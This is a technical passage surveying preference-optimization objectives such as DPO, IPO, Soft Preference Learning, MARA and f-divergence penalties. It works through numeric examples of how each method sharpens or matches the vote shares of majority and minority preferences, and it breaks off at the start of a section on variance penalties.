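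A separate reward model trained on single votes has the same infinite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model and it underfits, which keeps its margins finite and the policy closer to the reference model. The Anthropic reward models that Bai and colleagues checked are consistent with this explanation, since they were trained mostly on single votes and were still close to calibrated on test pairs. But a DPO policy's implicit reward might also be close to calibrated on test pairs if training stops early enough, so the difference comes more from how developers usually train these models than from the mathematics.

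### IPO and its finite target

The same paper traces the problem to the log-odds. It defines a family of objectives that maximise the average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) minus τ times the KL divergence. Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the source of the comparisons, τ has the same role as β, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Bradley-Terry holds, choosing the log-odds for Ψ gives the objective that PPO and DPO share. Log-odds have no upper limit, and raising a preference share from 98% to 99.1% adds about as much to them as raising it from 50% to 70%.

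Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the share itself for Ψ. Its loss, apart from a constant factor, is

L = E[ ( h(y_c, y_r) − 1/(2τ) )² ]

where h(y_c, y_r) is the same difference in log-odds as before, now for the chosen response over the rejected one. Every vote has a finite target. With τ = 0.1, each vote for A sets h a target of 5 and each vote for B a target of −5. A squared loss is lowest at the average of its targets, which for 70 votes against 30 is 2. With an even reference model, A's frequency is then 88%. For a unanimous pair h is 5, and A's frequency is 99.3%. In general, h = (p − 0.5)/τ.

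The comparison with DPO's 99.98% slightly favors IPO, because the same coefficient doesn't regularize both methods equally strongly. DPO with β = 0.42 also gives an h of 2 for a 70/30 vote. But even at that β, DPO has no finite optimum for a unanimous pair, while IPO does.

IPO can even come close to preference matching when the vote is not too lopsided. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and τ = 0.25, the policy gives the majority answer 60% of the time after a 60/40 vote and 69% of the time after a 70/30 vote. The match is worse for more lopsided votes. A 90/10 vote leads to 83%, and after a unanimous vote the policy still gives the rejected answer 12% of the time.

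None of this recovers a split that the data don't contain. IPO limits how far a single vote can move the policy, but the limit doesn't depend on how many other people would have agreed. With one vote per pair and τ = 0.1, an IPO policy that memorises the labels gives the chosen answer 99.3% of the time, whether 70 people in 100 would have agreed with the voter or all of them.

Papers write the formula differently, so it is worth checking before comparing their coefficients. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, puts the coefficient inside the square with a target of ½, which leaves the optimum unchanged. Raheja and Pochhi write the target as 1, which doubles h. With their formula, a coefficient of 0.1 turns a 70/30 vote into 98/2.

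### Smoothed and soft labels

Changing the labels can also keep DPO's margins finite. Label smoothing, a standard technique for training classifiers, treats each vote as slightly uncertain, for instance as 90% for the chosen answer and 10% for the other. For a single vote, the loss is then lowest at an implicit margin of log 9, or about 2.2. But with β = 0.1, this means an h of about 22. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the trained policy then gives the rejected answer about once for every 3.5 billion times it gives the chosen one. Uniform smoothing also gives every single-vote pair the same target, however contested the pair is.

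Soft labels use each pair's vote share. In the running example, this gives the same loss as training DPO on all 100 votes. Unlike majority labels, soft labels keep contested pairs distinct from unanimous ones. But DPO still divides the log-odds by β, so accurate soft labels again lead to 99.98%.

Soft labels based on only a few votes can have the same problem as hard labels, because three votes out of three give a label of 100%. A simple fix is to add one imaginary vote to each side, which turns three out of three into four out of five. With one real vote per pair, this rule gives every chosen answer a label of two thirds, which is the same as uniform smoothing.

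The table compares these choices for a coefficient of 0.1 and an even reference model.

| Training signal | h, 70/30 pair | A's frequency | h, unanimous pair | A's frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, every vote or soft labels | 8.5 | 99.98% | no finite value | approaches 100% |
| DPO, majority label | no finite value | approaches 100% | no finite value | approaches 100% |
| DPO, majority label smoothed to 90% | 22 | above 99.9999% | 22 | above 99.9999% |
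| DPO, every vote smoothed to 90% | 6.6 | 99.87% | 22 | above 99.9999% |
| IPO, every vote | 2 | 88% | 5 | 99.3% |
| IPO, majority label | 5 | 99.3% | 5 | 99.3% |

### Majority and minority margins during training

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured what happens to minority preferences during DPO training. They took multiple-choice survey questions on global issues that people in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa had answered, and used GPT-3.5 to turn the questions into short dialogues. The policy had to state an opinion and then write a reply that expressed it. For each preference pair, they drew the chosen opinion from a country's actual distribution of answers and picked the rejected one at random from the remaining options.

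Yao and colleagues trained two small models, GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B, first on written answers and then with DPO at β = 0.1. Each country had training sets of two sizes to suit the models: 14,321 and 176,905 pairs for the United States, 6,684 and 80,364 for Pakistan, and 4,960 and 54,896 for South Africa. They then tracked the implicit margin between chosen and rejected responses on test pairs. The margin rose during training when the chosen response expressed the most common opinion. When it expressed the least common one, the margin was negative and kept falling in both models.

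A perfectly calibrated implicit reward would also have negative margins on minority preferences. Yao and colleagues interpret these margins as DPO failing on minority preferences because the opposing loss terms can cancel each other out. One of their questions asks how well the European Union is responding to climate change. 56% of people chose "somewhat good job" and 24% chose "somewhat bad job", a 70/30 split between those two. The calibrated margin is the log-odds of that split, which is +0.85 when "somewhat good job" is the chosen answer and −0.85 when "somewhat bad job" is. For an answer with 6% support against the one with 56%, the calibrated margin is −2.2. The opposing loss terms balance at these values, which is how DPO represents the split. The falling curves would be evidence of a fault in the implicit reward only if they went well below the log-odds of the survey shares, and Yao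 and colleagues do not make that comparison.

Their other measurement is better evidence because it concerns the policy itself. They compared the model's probabilities for the opinions with the country's real distribution, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different.

| Country | GPT-2 Large, before DPO | GPT-2 Large, after DPO | Pythia-2.8B, before DPO | Pythia-2.8B, after DPO |
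|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.122 | 0.352 |
| Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.126 | 0.328 |
| South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.137 | 0.386 |

DPO moved the policy away from the population in all six cases, and the distance rose quickly early in training. This is the direction the formula predicts. The model had already learned roughly the right proportions from the written answers, so its odds between the two climate opinions should have started near 7 to 3. The best DPO policy multiplies them by another (7/3)^10, which makes about 11,000 to 1. The distances don't show how close the models came to that optimum, and both models are old and very small by current standards. (The remedy in the paper trains the distribution of opinions with a loss of its own.)

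### Which pairs people compare

The optimal policy also depends on which answers the labelers compare. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that IPO's optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(w/τ), where w is the answer's average win rate against the answers sampled during data collection.

The running example can be extended with a bad answer, C, that everybody ranks below both A and B. If the data contain only A and B, IPO with τ = 0.1 favours A over B by 88 to 12, as above. If half of the sampled answers are C and the rest are evenly divided between A and B, the ratio is 73 to 27, even though preferences between A and B haven't changed. This happens because the comparisons with C set the same target for A as for B, which draws the two closer together. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, when preferences follow a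 consistent order and the win rates meet a further condition, sampling the better answers more often widens the gaps between them in the policy.

Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum is the same for every way of sampling if, and only if, the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. When they don't, more data will not remove the dependence on sampling. In the earlier example, 70 people rank four answers A, B, C, D and 30 rank them B, C, D, A. If people compare only A with B, the implicit reward predicts that 70% prefer A, and at β = 0.1, A makes up 99.98% of the policy's A and B answers. If they compare all pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts that 43% prefer A to B. Dividing by β magnifies this small preference for B, and A's share falls to about 6%. Under IPO with τ = 0.1, the same change in sampling reduces A's share from 88% to 38%.

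Sampling matters more when developers repeat the process, using the latest policy to generate new answers or as the new reference model. If each round's policy becomes the next reference model, DPO counts the same votes again every round. In the running example, with β = 1 and an even initial reference model, A's probability rises from 70% after the first round to 98.6% after the fifth. For IPO, Chen and colleagues prove that fully replacing the reference model with the latest policy each round drives the policy to a single answer when preferences have a strict enough order. Keeping some weight on a fixed reference model prevents total collapse, but the policy may still become very concentrated.

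Experiments tested this on 4,924 sets of four responses from the HelpSteer dataset. Stronger refreshing or heavier use of the policy's own answers brought the final entropy close to zero. These runs iterated the formula 3,000 times without training a language model, and they computed preference shares by applying a logistic function to quality scores rather than by counting votes. The results are therefore better evidence for the mathematics than for what a few rounds of real training will do.

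### DPO and PPO compared

In the ideal case, DPO and PPO produce the same policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that if some reward function minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, the best DPO policy is also the best policy for that reward under the KL penalty, whether or not the preferences follow Bradley-Terry. Perfectly optimised PPO, using a reward model trained on all pairs of the four answers, would therefore reach the same 6%, with the same division by β.

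In practice, DPO and PPO depart from that shared target in different ways. DPO never divides scores by a standard deviation, so the preference strengths implied by a 51/49 vote and a 98/2 vote keep their proper ratio as long as the votes are in the data. DPO can also change the probability of an answer that the policy almost never produces, because the dataset contains its text, while PPO has to sample the answer first.

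The DPO loss constrains the policy less than PPO's objective does. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as built into the loss through the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi point out that this holds only at the optimum and doesn't restrain the policy during training. The constraint may be loose even at the optimum, since *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that DPO and IPO both control the ratio between two answers' probabilities without keeping either probability near the reference model's.

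Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B 40% each and a third answer, C, 20%, and that C was never compared with anything. If the vote between A and B is 70/30 and β = 0.1, a policy with A at about 80%, B at 0.02% and C still at 20% minimises the DPO loss. A policy with A at 10%, B at 0.002% and C at 90% has exactly the same loss. Under PPO, a policy that drifted towards C would produce it in training, and both the reward model's score for C and the KL penalty would then act on the policy. Raheja and Pochhi cite a similar theorem, that offline methods such as DPO need data covering the responses of every policy they might arrive at, whereas online methods such as PPO need to cover only the best policy's responses. One output in Yao and colleagues' study may be an example of such drift under DPO. Asked about the European Union's climate record, GPT-2 Large after DPO answered "about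 right", which was not one of the survey's options, though a single output could have other causes.

Another difference is that with PPO, a developer can test the reward model against held-out votes and correct its margins before any policy is trained on them. They can test DPO's implicit reward the same way, but the policy defines that reward. If the implicit margin on a 70/30 pair has overshot to 1.7, bringing it back to 0.85 means retraining the policy.

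## Changing the penalty so that outputs match preference shares

The best policy under the usual objective gives the majority's preferred answer a larger share of outputs than its share of votes, so researchers have proposed objectives with a different best policy. Most change the penalty, and one changes the reward.

### Deriving the penalty from the target

Xiao and colleagues start from the policy they want and work backwards. They add an unknown term R to the reward of each response, so that for one prompt the policy maximises

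Σ_y π(y) · [ r(y) + R(π(y)) ]

They then ask which function R makes the best policy proportional to e^(r(y)), which is preference matching. At the best policy, a small increase in probability is worth the same for every response:

r(y) + R(π(y)) + π(y) · R′(π(y)) = constant

If the policy matches preferences, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant, and the condition becomes R(π) + π R′(π) = −log π + constant. This has to hold at every probability, so the derivatives of the two sides must also be equal:

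π R″(π) + 2 R′(π) + 1/π = 0

The first two terms together are the second derivative of π R(π), so integrating twice solves the equation:

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

The constants C₁ and C₂ don't affect which policy is best. C₁ adds the same amount for every policy. C₂/π(y), multiplied by π(y) and summed over all responses, equals C₂ times the number of responses, which is also the same for every policy. The remaining term, −log π(y), averaged over the policy's own responses, is the policy's entropy, so the solution is an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1.

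In the running example, a policy that always answers A has an average reward of 0.85 and zero entropy, for a total of 0.85. A 50/50 policy has a total of 0.42 + 0.69 = 1.12, and a 70/30 policy has the highest total, 0.59 + 0.61 = 1.20. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an older family of methods, also adds an entropy bonus, but its users tune the bonus's weight to improve performance. The weight doesn't need tuning with a calibrated reward model, because the model's scores are already in log-odds.

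Xiao and colleagues also claim a version for preference models that replace e^r with another increasing function g(r). Their proof sets the reward equal to g⁻¹(π) plus a constant, which is correct for the exponential function but not in general. For example, if g(r) = r and answers A and B have rewards of 7 and 3, people split 70/30, but the best policy under the proposed penalty always answers A. The entropy result for Bradley-Terry rewards does not depend on this step.

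### Why the plain version breaks down on text

When Xiao and colleagues trained language models with the entropy bonus alone, the models stopped writing readable text. One sign was higher perplexity, which roughly measures how many tokens a model is choosing between at each step and is calculated as the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,343.56, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty. Llama-2-7B only went from 5.48 to 7.15, but one of its printed outputs ends by repeating the word "thank" over and over.

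Preference matching can produce bad responses often, because it gives some probability to every possible response and bad responses vastly outnumber good ones. If people prefer A to each of 100 bad answers by 99 to 1, a policy that matches all these preferences gives A only about half the time, because the bad answers' small shares add up.

With real text the numbers are far worse. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^470 possible strings of 100 tokens. Even if 10^100 of them made sense, the reward model would have to score nonsense about 850 points lower to keep it below half of the output. Reward models have seen little nonsense in training and have no reason to produce margins like that. (This doesn't explain the repeated "thank", since random strings have much more entropy than one repeated word. Something else probably went wrong in that run.)

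The repair is to reserve the entropy bonus for responses that the reference model finds reasonably likely. With a threshold c, the conditional version maximises the average of

r(y) − log π(y), if π_ref(y) ≥ c

r(y) − log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ), if π_ref(y) < c

The second line is the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1. The best policy gives responses above the threshold probabilities proportional to e^(r(y)), and those below it probabilities proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)). Responses above the threshold therefore appear in proportion to their votes, and nonsense stays rare because the reference model almost never generates it.

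However, this change can give an unusual minority answer a smaller share than the ordinary penalty would. Suppose the reference model gives A 60% of the time and B 5%, and c is 0.3. The reference model's discount then applies only to B, so the policy favours A over B by 97.9% to 2.1%. The ordinary penalty at β = 1 would give 96.6% to 3.4%.

The theorem also applies the threshold c to complete responses, while the experiments, which set c between 0.1 and 0.5, presumably apply it to individual tokens. At most ten complete responses can each have a probability of at least 0.1, and a typical response of 100 tokens is far less likely than that, so applying these thresholds to complete responses would almost always leave the ordinary penalty in force. The results, however, differ clearly from those of the ordinary penalty. If the code does compare each token's probability with c, the best policy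 weights each response y by e^(r(y)) times the product of the reference probabilities of all the tokens in y that fall below c. The probabilities of two responses then match the votes only if those products are equal, for example because neither response contains such a token.

### Results on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B

Xiao and colleagues score a policy by generating two responses to each test prompt and comparing two probability splits between them. The first split uses the policy's probabilities for the two responses, rescaled to add up to 1, and the second uses the reward model's scores. The preference matching divergence is the KL divergence of the first split from the second, averaged over prompts, and it is zero for a perfect match. They took the prompts and comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using 40% of the training set for the reward model and another 40%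 for PPO.

The table gives the two headline results, followed by OPT-1.3B at β = 1.

| Model | β | Penalty | Divergence | Length | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | Ordinary KL | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | Conditional, c = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | Ordinary KL | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | Conditional, c = 0.5 | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |
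| OPT-1.3B | 1 | Ordinary KL | 1.17 | 89 | 6.64 | 1.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | Conditional, c = 0.5 | 0.89 | 241 | 6.78 | 1.57 |

The divergence fell in all 18 combinations of model, β and threshold, but the remaining divergences are large. A policy that is certain of one response has a divergence of −log s, where s is the reward model's predicted share for that response. A policy would therefore have a divergence of 1.57 if it were certain of a response with a predicted share of 21%. A policy that always gave the minority's answer on a prompt with a 70/30 split would have a lower divergence, 1.20.

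At β = 0.1, OPT's fall in divergence from 1.16 to 0.68 shows a better match to a sharpened version of the reward model's prediction. The experiments first divide the reward by β, and the paper uses the same division to define the reward model's split, which is the target. This turns a 70/30 vote into a target of 99.98/0.02. A policy that answered 70/30 would have a divergence of 1.93 from that target, while one that always chose the majority answer would have almost none. At β = 1, where the target is the reward model's real prediction, OPT reduced the divergence by 24%, compared with 41% at β = 0.1.

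Conditional training also more than doubled response length in these runs. With c = 0.1, the average length was 256 or 257 in every run, which looks like a cap. The reported entropy fell in all 18 runs, although the method adds an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the policy concentrates on responses above the threshold.

Length is another possible explanation. The entropies are near 1 for texts of 100 tokens or more, so they must be per-token averages. Multiplying Llama's averages by its average response length gives an entropy per response that rises from about 113 to about 200. A bonus of −log π for each likely token is never negative, so a policy can increase its total bonus by writing more tokens, without varying its answers.

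Response length may also have improved the divergence. If most responses reach the same length cap, differences in length no longer push the policy's splits towards 0 or 1, so the divergence could improve even if the policy represents no additional opinion. Comparing responses of equal length would separate the effect of length from any increase in the opinions represented.

The target comes from a reward model trained mostly on single votes. No one counted how many people preferred each test response, so a lower divergence from that target does not show that any human minority's preferences got a fairer share of the outputs.

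### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

Slocum and colleagues keep both parts of the KL penalty, the entropy and the cross-entropy, but give each its own coefficient. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

The best policy is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · e^(r(y)/α), so with a calibrated reward model

log( π(A) / π(B) ) = (β/α) · log( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ) + (1/α) · log( p / (1 − p) )

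Ordinary RLHF is the special case α = β. Setting α to 1 leaves the votes' log-odds unchanged, and β sets how much of the reference model's preference remains. If the reference model gives A 20% of the time, 70% of votes favor A, and β is 0.1, the policy's log-odds for A are 0.1 × (−1.39) + 0.85 = 0.71, so it gives A about 67% of the time. Under the ordinary penalty, the same policy would give A 36.8% of the time at β = 1 and 99.92% at β = 0.1.

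Slocum and colleagues call the case α = 1 proportional representation. The outputs match preference shares exactly only if β is zero or the reference model gives the responses equal probability. For long texts, the remaining bias toward the reference model can matter. If the reference model makes B's text 14,000 times as likely as A's, the policy produces A 47% of the time with α = 1 and β = 0.1. That is still a big improvement over the ordinary penalty at β = 1, which would give A about 0.02%.

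GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same policy by adding an entropy bonus of weight η to the ordinary KL penalty, which makes α equal to β + η. A developer who uses PPO with β = 0.1 could therefore aim for α = 1 by adding an entropy bonus of weight 0.9. Slocum and colleagues say that the bonuses usually used to encourage exploration in reinforcement learning are orders of magnitude smaller than theirs.

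There is also a version without a reward model, and all the experiments use it. It solves the formula for the reward and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry loss, as DPO does:

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( α log( π_θ(y_c|x) / π_θ(y_r|x) ) − β log( π_ref(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) ) ]

Whatever α is, this version has the same weakness as DPO when each comparison has only one vote. Even α = 1 produces a 70/30 split only if the data contain votes for both responses or the policy generalises across similar prompts.

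### A temperature for whole texts

The best policy for Soft Preference Learning can also be written as the best DPO policy with every text's probability raised to the power β/α and then rescaled. Slocum and colleagues call α/β the global temperature, by analogy with ordinary sampling temperature, which does the same thing to one token at a time.

Ordinary and global temperature can make different texts the most likely. Suppose a policy starts a response with X 35% of the time and always continues the same way. It starts with Y 65% of the time and then chooses between two continuations, 60/40. The text that starts with X has a probability of 35%, and the two that start with Y have probabilities of 39% and 26%. At an ordinary temperature of 2, the text that starts with X rises to 42% and becomes the most likely, while the 39% text falls to 32%. At a global temperature of 2, the probabilities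 are 34%, 36% and 30%, so the order stays the same.

For single-token answers, the two temperatures are identical. Sampling a perfectly trained DPO policy with β = 0.1 at a temperature of 10 would produce the same 67% as the example with a 20/80 reference model. The case for retraining with separate coefficients therefore depends on longer answers, where a high token temperature makes odd tokens more likely at every step.

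### How far alpha could go

For the main experiment, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's preference data for 5,000 steps, keeping β at 0.1 and raising the global temperature from 1 to 11. They compared the results with DPO sampled at token temperatures from 1 to 1.5 and with three common ways of cutting off unlikely tokens. For each of 500 test prompts, they drew 16 responses. They measured diversity by the distance between the responses' embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) and by a language model's ratings of how much the responses disagreed and how varied their content was. The quality measures were a chatbot benchmark, the score from a separate reward model and the likelihood under the reference model.

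Across nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, Soft Preference Learning had a better quality-diversity trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine, and than every sampling method in six. In one example, the models wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. DPO kept reusing the same name for the doctor, and raising its token temperature to 1.4 added variety but also produced many non-words. Soft Preference Learning at a global temperature of 2 was about as varied, with far fewer errors.

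The best results came from temperatures between ordinary DPO and proportional representation. The next table applies the formula to a 70/30 vote at settings in the tested range and at the untested value of 10, where α is exactly 1.

| Global temperature | α | A's frequency, 50/50 reference | A's frequency, 20/80 reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.92% |
| 1.2 | 0.12 | 99.91% | 99.7% |
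| 2 | 0.2 | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 89.3% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 70.0% | 67.0% |
| 11 | 1.1 | 68.4% | 65.6% |

At a temperature of 2, the ideal policy still gives the minority's answer less than 3% of the time. The method reduces DPO's sharpening, but the settings that worked well in practice still produce answer shares far from the vote shares.

Slocum and colleagues suspect that quality falls at high α because a policy that matches the votes more closely also reproduces their noise, which sharpening would remove. They didn't test this explanation, which could be tested by comparing prompts where voters were careless with prompts where they really disagreed.

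The formula points to another possible cause, which would operate even with perfect votes. At a global temperature of 10, the formula raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 0.1. Suppose a sensible text of 100 tokens has a reference probability of 10^−70 and a string of gibberish has one of 10^−600. The sensible text's advantage shrinks from 530 orders of magnitude to 53, while gibberish strings might outnumber sensible ones by hundreds of orders of magnitude. The best policy would then write almost nothing but gibberish, as happened with the plain entropy bonus.

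The trained models never produced mostly nonsense, even at a temperature of 11. The loss only compares texts in the dataset, so no part of it directly raises the probability of gibberish. This helps readability, but it also means the trained policy probably differs from the one in the formula, so its response frequencies on contested prompts would have to be measured.

### Problem-solving, calibration and political views

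The remaining experiments with Soft Preference Learning test how the extra variety can be useful. In best-of-N sampling, a model tries a problem N times and succeeds if any attempt is right. Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI-generated preferences, and tested it on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and the harder MATH benchmark. These are the success rates with 128 attempts.

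| Problems | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | Global temperature 1.1 | Global temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH, medium | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |
| MATH, hard | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |

Variety helps on hard problems because small gains in a low success rate add up over repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem 0.2% of the time, it has a 23% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and raising the rate to 0.6% lifts that chance to 54%. On a problem it solves 10% of the time, a drop to 8% barely changes that chance. Standard DPO was still the best on medium problems. When both methods also used min-p sampling, which drops tokens that are much less likely than the top one, DPO did better on hard GSM8K problems and Soft Preference Learning did better on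 hard MATH problems. The useful temperatures here were 1.1 and 1.2, at which a 70/30 vote would still produce outputs split more unevenly than 99/1.

The calibration test used two multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions. DPO left the model less well calibrated than before preference training. Higher global temperatures reduced the calibration error, eventually to below the starting model's, while accuracy stayed similar. But each answer was a single token (A, B, C or D), so adjusting the ordinary temperature should achieve the same thing without retraining, and Slocum and colleagues say that it works well for such questions. The test also measured confidence against whether answers were correct, not against how many people prefer them.

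An experiment in an appendix comes closest to testing minority views. The models wrote 32 open-ended responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass test, such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong". GPT-4o mini rated each response from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and the spread for each statement was the standard deviation of its ratings. For the median statement, the spread was similar for DPO at a token temperature of 1.4 and Soft Preference Learning at a global temperature of 2, and both had a larger spread than ordinary DPO. Soft Preference Learning's responses were more coherent.

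A larger spread isn't necessarily more accurate. A model that disagrees with a statement 70% of the time has the same standard deviation as one that agrees with it 70% of the time, and the appendix doesn't compare the models' responses with any population's opinions. Garbled text can also add to the spread. One high-temperature DPO response that broke down into fragments and stray code received a 4, the score for strong agreement.

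### Other divergences

Instead of adding entropy, one can keep a penalty on distance from the reference model and measure the distance differently. An f-divergence is the reference model's average of f(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where f is a convex function that equals zero at 1. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the ordinary reverse KL penalty, and f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL penalty. For smooth choices like these, the best policy is

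π(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹( (r(y) − λ) / β )

as long as this gives valid probabilities. The constant λ makes them add up to 1. For reverse KL, the inverse function is an exponential, so λ turns into a common factor and cancels when one compares two responses. For other divergences it stays inside the function and affects the comparison.

Xiao and colleagues leave λ out of their general formula. For forward KL, GX-Chen and colleagues derive the solution β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ is above every reward. Without this constant, the formula becomes −β · π_ref(y) / r(y). If A scores 5.85, B scores 5 and the reference model gives them equal probability, that formula would give A 46%, less than B, at any value of β. The correct share at β = 1 is 68%.

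Their main conclusion still holds after the correction, because 68% still differs from 70%, and no divergence other than reverse KL matches every vote split, even when the reference model gives both responses equally often and β = 1. Their stronger claim, that preference collapse occurs under any f-divergence, does not hold. Suppose the reference model gives A only once in a million times and β is 0.1. The reverse KL optimum gives A about 0.5% of the time, but the forward KL optimum gives it 88% of the time, since Λ can come arbitrarily close to A's score. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, in the limiting case, the forward KL optimum may use responses that the reference model never gives, if they score higher than all those it does give.

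This keeps a popular answer from disappearing when the reference model hardly ever gives it, but it doesn't help an unpopular one. If B is the answer that the reference model hardly ever gives, Λ stays well above B's score, and B disappears under both penalties.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that this objective's gradient is not the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target, so the objective does not inherit the coverage of every peak that forward KL is known for. This matters for current training because GRPO may have estimated the forward KL divergence by accident. As one of their baselines, Slocum and colleagues tested a DPO variant that uses other f-divergences, with seven settings from reverse to forward KL. They found that settings beyond forward KL produced incoherent text.

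### Equal shares for every good answer

GX-Chen and colleagues leave the penalty alone and change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for what counts as a good response. Among the good responses in a batch, the one that the reference model finds most likely becomes the anchor, z. Responses below the threshold keep their reward, and every good response y gets

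R̄(y) = R(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

The addition is larger for good responses that are less likely under the reference model, and at the optimum it exactly offsets the reference model's bias. Suppose the reference model chooses A 20% of the time and B 80%, β = 0.1, and the threshold is low enough for both to pass. As the anchor, B keeps its score of 0, while A's score changes from 0.85 to 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14. This multiplies the reference odds of 1 to 4 by e^(0.14/0.1) = 4, so the policy chooses each response half the time.

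The policy would also answer 50/50 after a vote of 51/49 or 99/1, provided both answers passed the threshold. If only A passes, A is its own anchor, so nothing changes and the policy gives A 99.92% of the time. Whether the minority's answer gets half of the output or almost none therefore depends on the threshold, and the size of the minority has no further effect. For reward models, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of the scores in each batch, so the same answer could pass in one batch and fail in another.

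Equal shares make sense when all good answers are equally right, as in the task of outputting 1 or 2 at random. Many MARA runs on that task learned a nearly even mix, unlike the ordinary runs. GX-Chen's team also used a reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts, then counted meaningfully different answers to creative questions. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.88 with RLOO (a relative of GRPO), 4.14 with MARA and reverse KL, and 4.62 with MARA and forward KL. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the last gain over RLOO stands out. Scores from a second reward model, not used in training, also rose from 1.28 with RLOO to 1.45 with MARA and reverse KL and 1.60 with MARA and forward KL.

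A small change would make the same idea match preference shares. Adding β · (R(y) − R(z)) to a good response's new reward makes the best policy proportional to e^(R(y)) among good responses. In the example, A's reward becomes 0.22, and the policy splits its answers 70/30 even though the reference model splits them 20/80. The threshold would exclude any nonsense that the reward model scored below it. This variant follows from the algebra, but the published experiments all use equal shares.

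### Three wordings of A and one of B

People care about what an answer says, and a model can say most things in several ways. This is a problem for every method that matches or equalises individual texts. Xiao and colleagues define preference matching over texts, so their definition fails whenever one view has more wordings than another.

Suppose view A has three wordings that each score 0.85, and view B has one that scores 0. Voters prefer each wording of A to B by 70% to 30%. Matching gives each text a probability proportional to e^r, so each wording of A gets 7 parts and B gets 3. The policy expresses view A 21 times out of 24, or 87.5% of the time, even though only 70% of voters prefer it. If A had one wording and B had 1,000, the policy would express view A, which the majority prefers, 0.2% of the time.

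Economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem in models of travel choice. Repainting half of a city's red buses blue should not make drivers switch to the bus, but a model that treats each colour as a separate option predicts that it will. Voting theorists call a rule that avoids this problem independent of clones, meaning that adding near-copies of a candidate neither helps nor hurts the other candidates.

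The old KL penalty does better than its replacements by this standard. If the reference model expresses each view half the time and divides view A equally among its three wordings, each wording starts with a sixth of the probability instead of a half, and the total for A doesn't change.

| Method | How often the policy takes view A |
|---|---|
| Ordinary KL, β = 1 | 70.0% |
| Preference matching over texts | 87.5% |
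| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 86.3% |
| MARA, all four texts above the threshold | 75.0% |

The 70% in the first row depends on the reference model being evenly split between the views. Even without that split, the number of wordings for each view doesn't affect the result. This holds for any β and for f-divergence penalties, whose best policies are also proportional to the reference probabilities. Those probabilities reflect how often the reference model takes each view, which biases the policy, and how it divides a view among wordings, which the policy needs. An entropy bonus over texts weakens or removes both kinds of information.

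In principle, the entropy bonus could apply to the choice of view, and the KL penalty, at a weight of 1, only to the choice of wording within a view. If all wordings of a view score the same, the best policy chooses each view in proportion to e^r and words it as the reference model would. This gives a 70/30 split however many wordings there are. Gibberish would count as one view instead of 10^470 texts, so an ordinary low score would be enough to make it rare.

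The difficulty is then deciding which texts express the same view. A classifier would have to sort the policy's responses during training, and its categories would affect the result. If it split A into "A for reasons of cost" and "A for reasons of fairness", and both kept A's score, A's combined share would rise from 70% to 82%.

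## Turning uncertainty into caution through penalties and down-weighting

The objectives in the last section use only one score per response, so they don't account for the reward model's uncertainty. Other methods use that uncertainty to make training more cautious.

### A variance penalty on a divisive answer

The simplest method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean score:

r′(y) = μ(y) − λ · s(y)²

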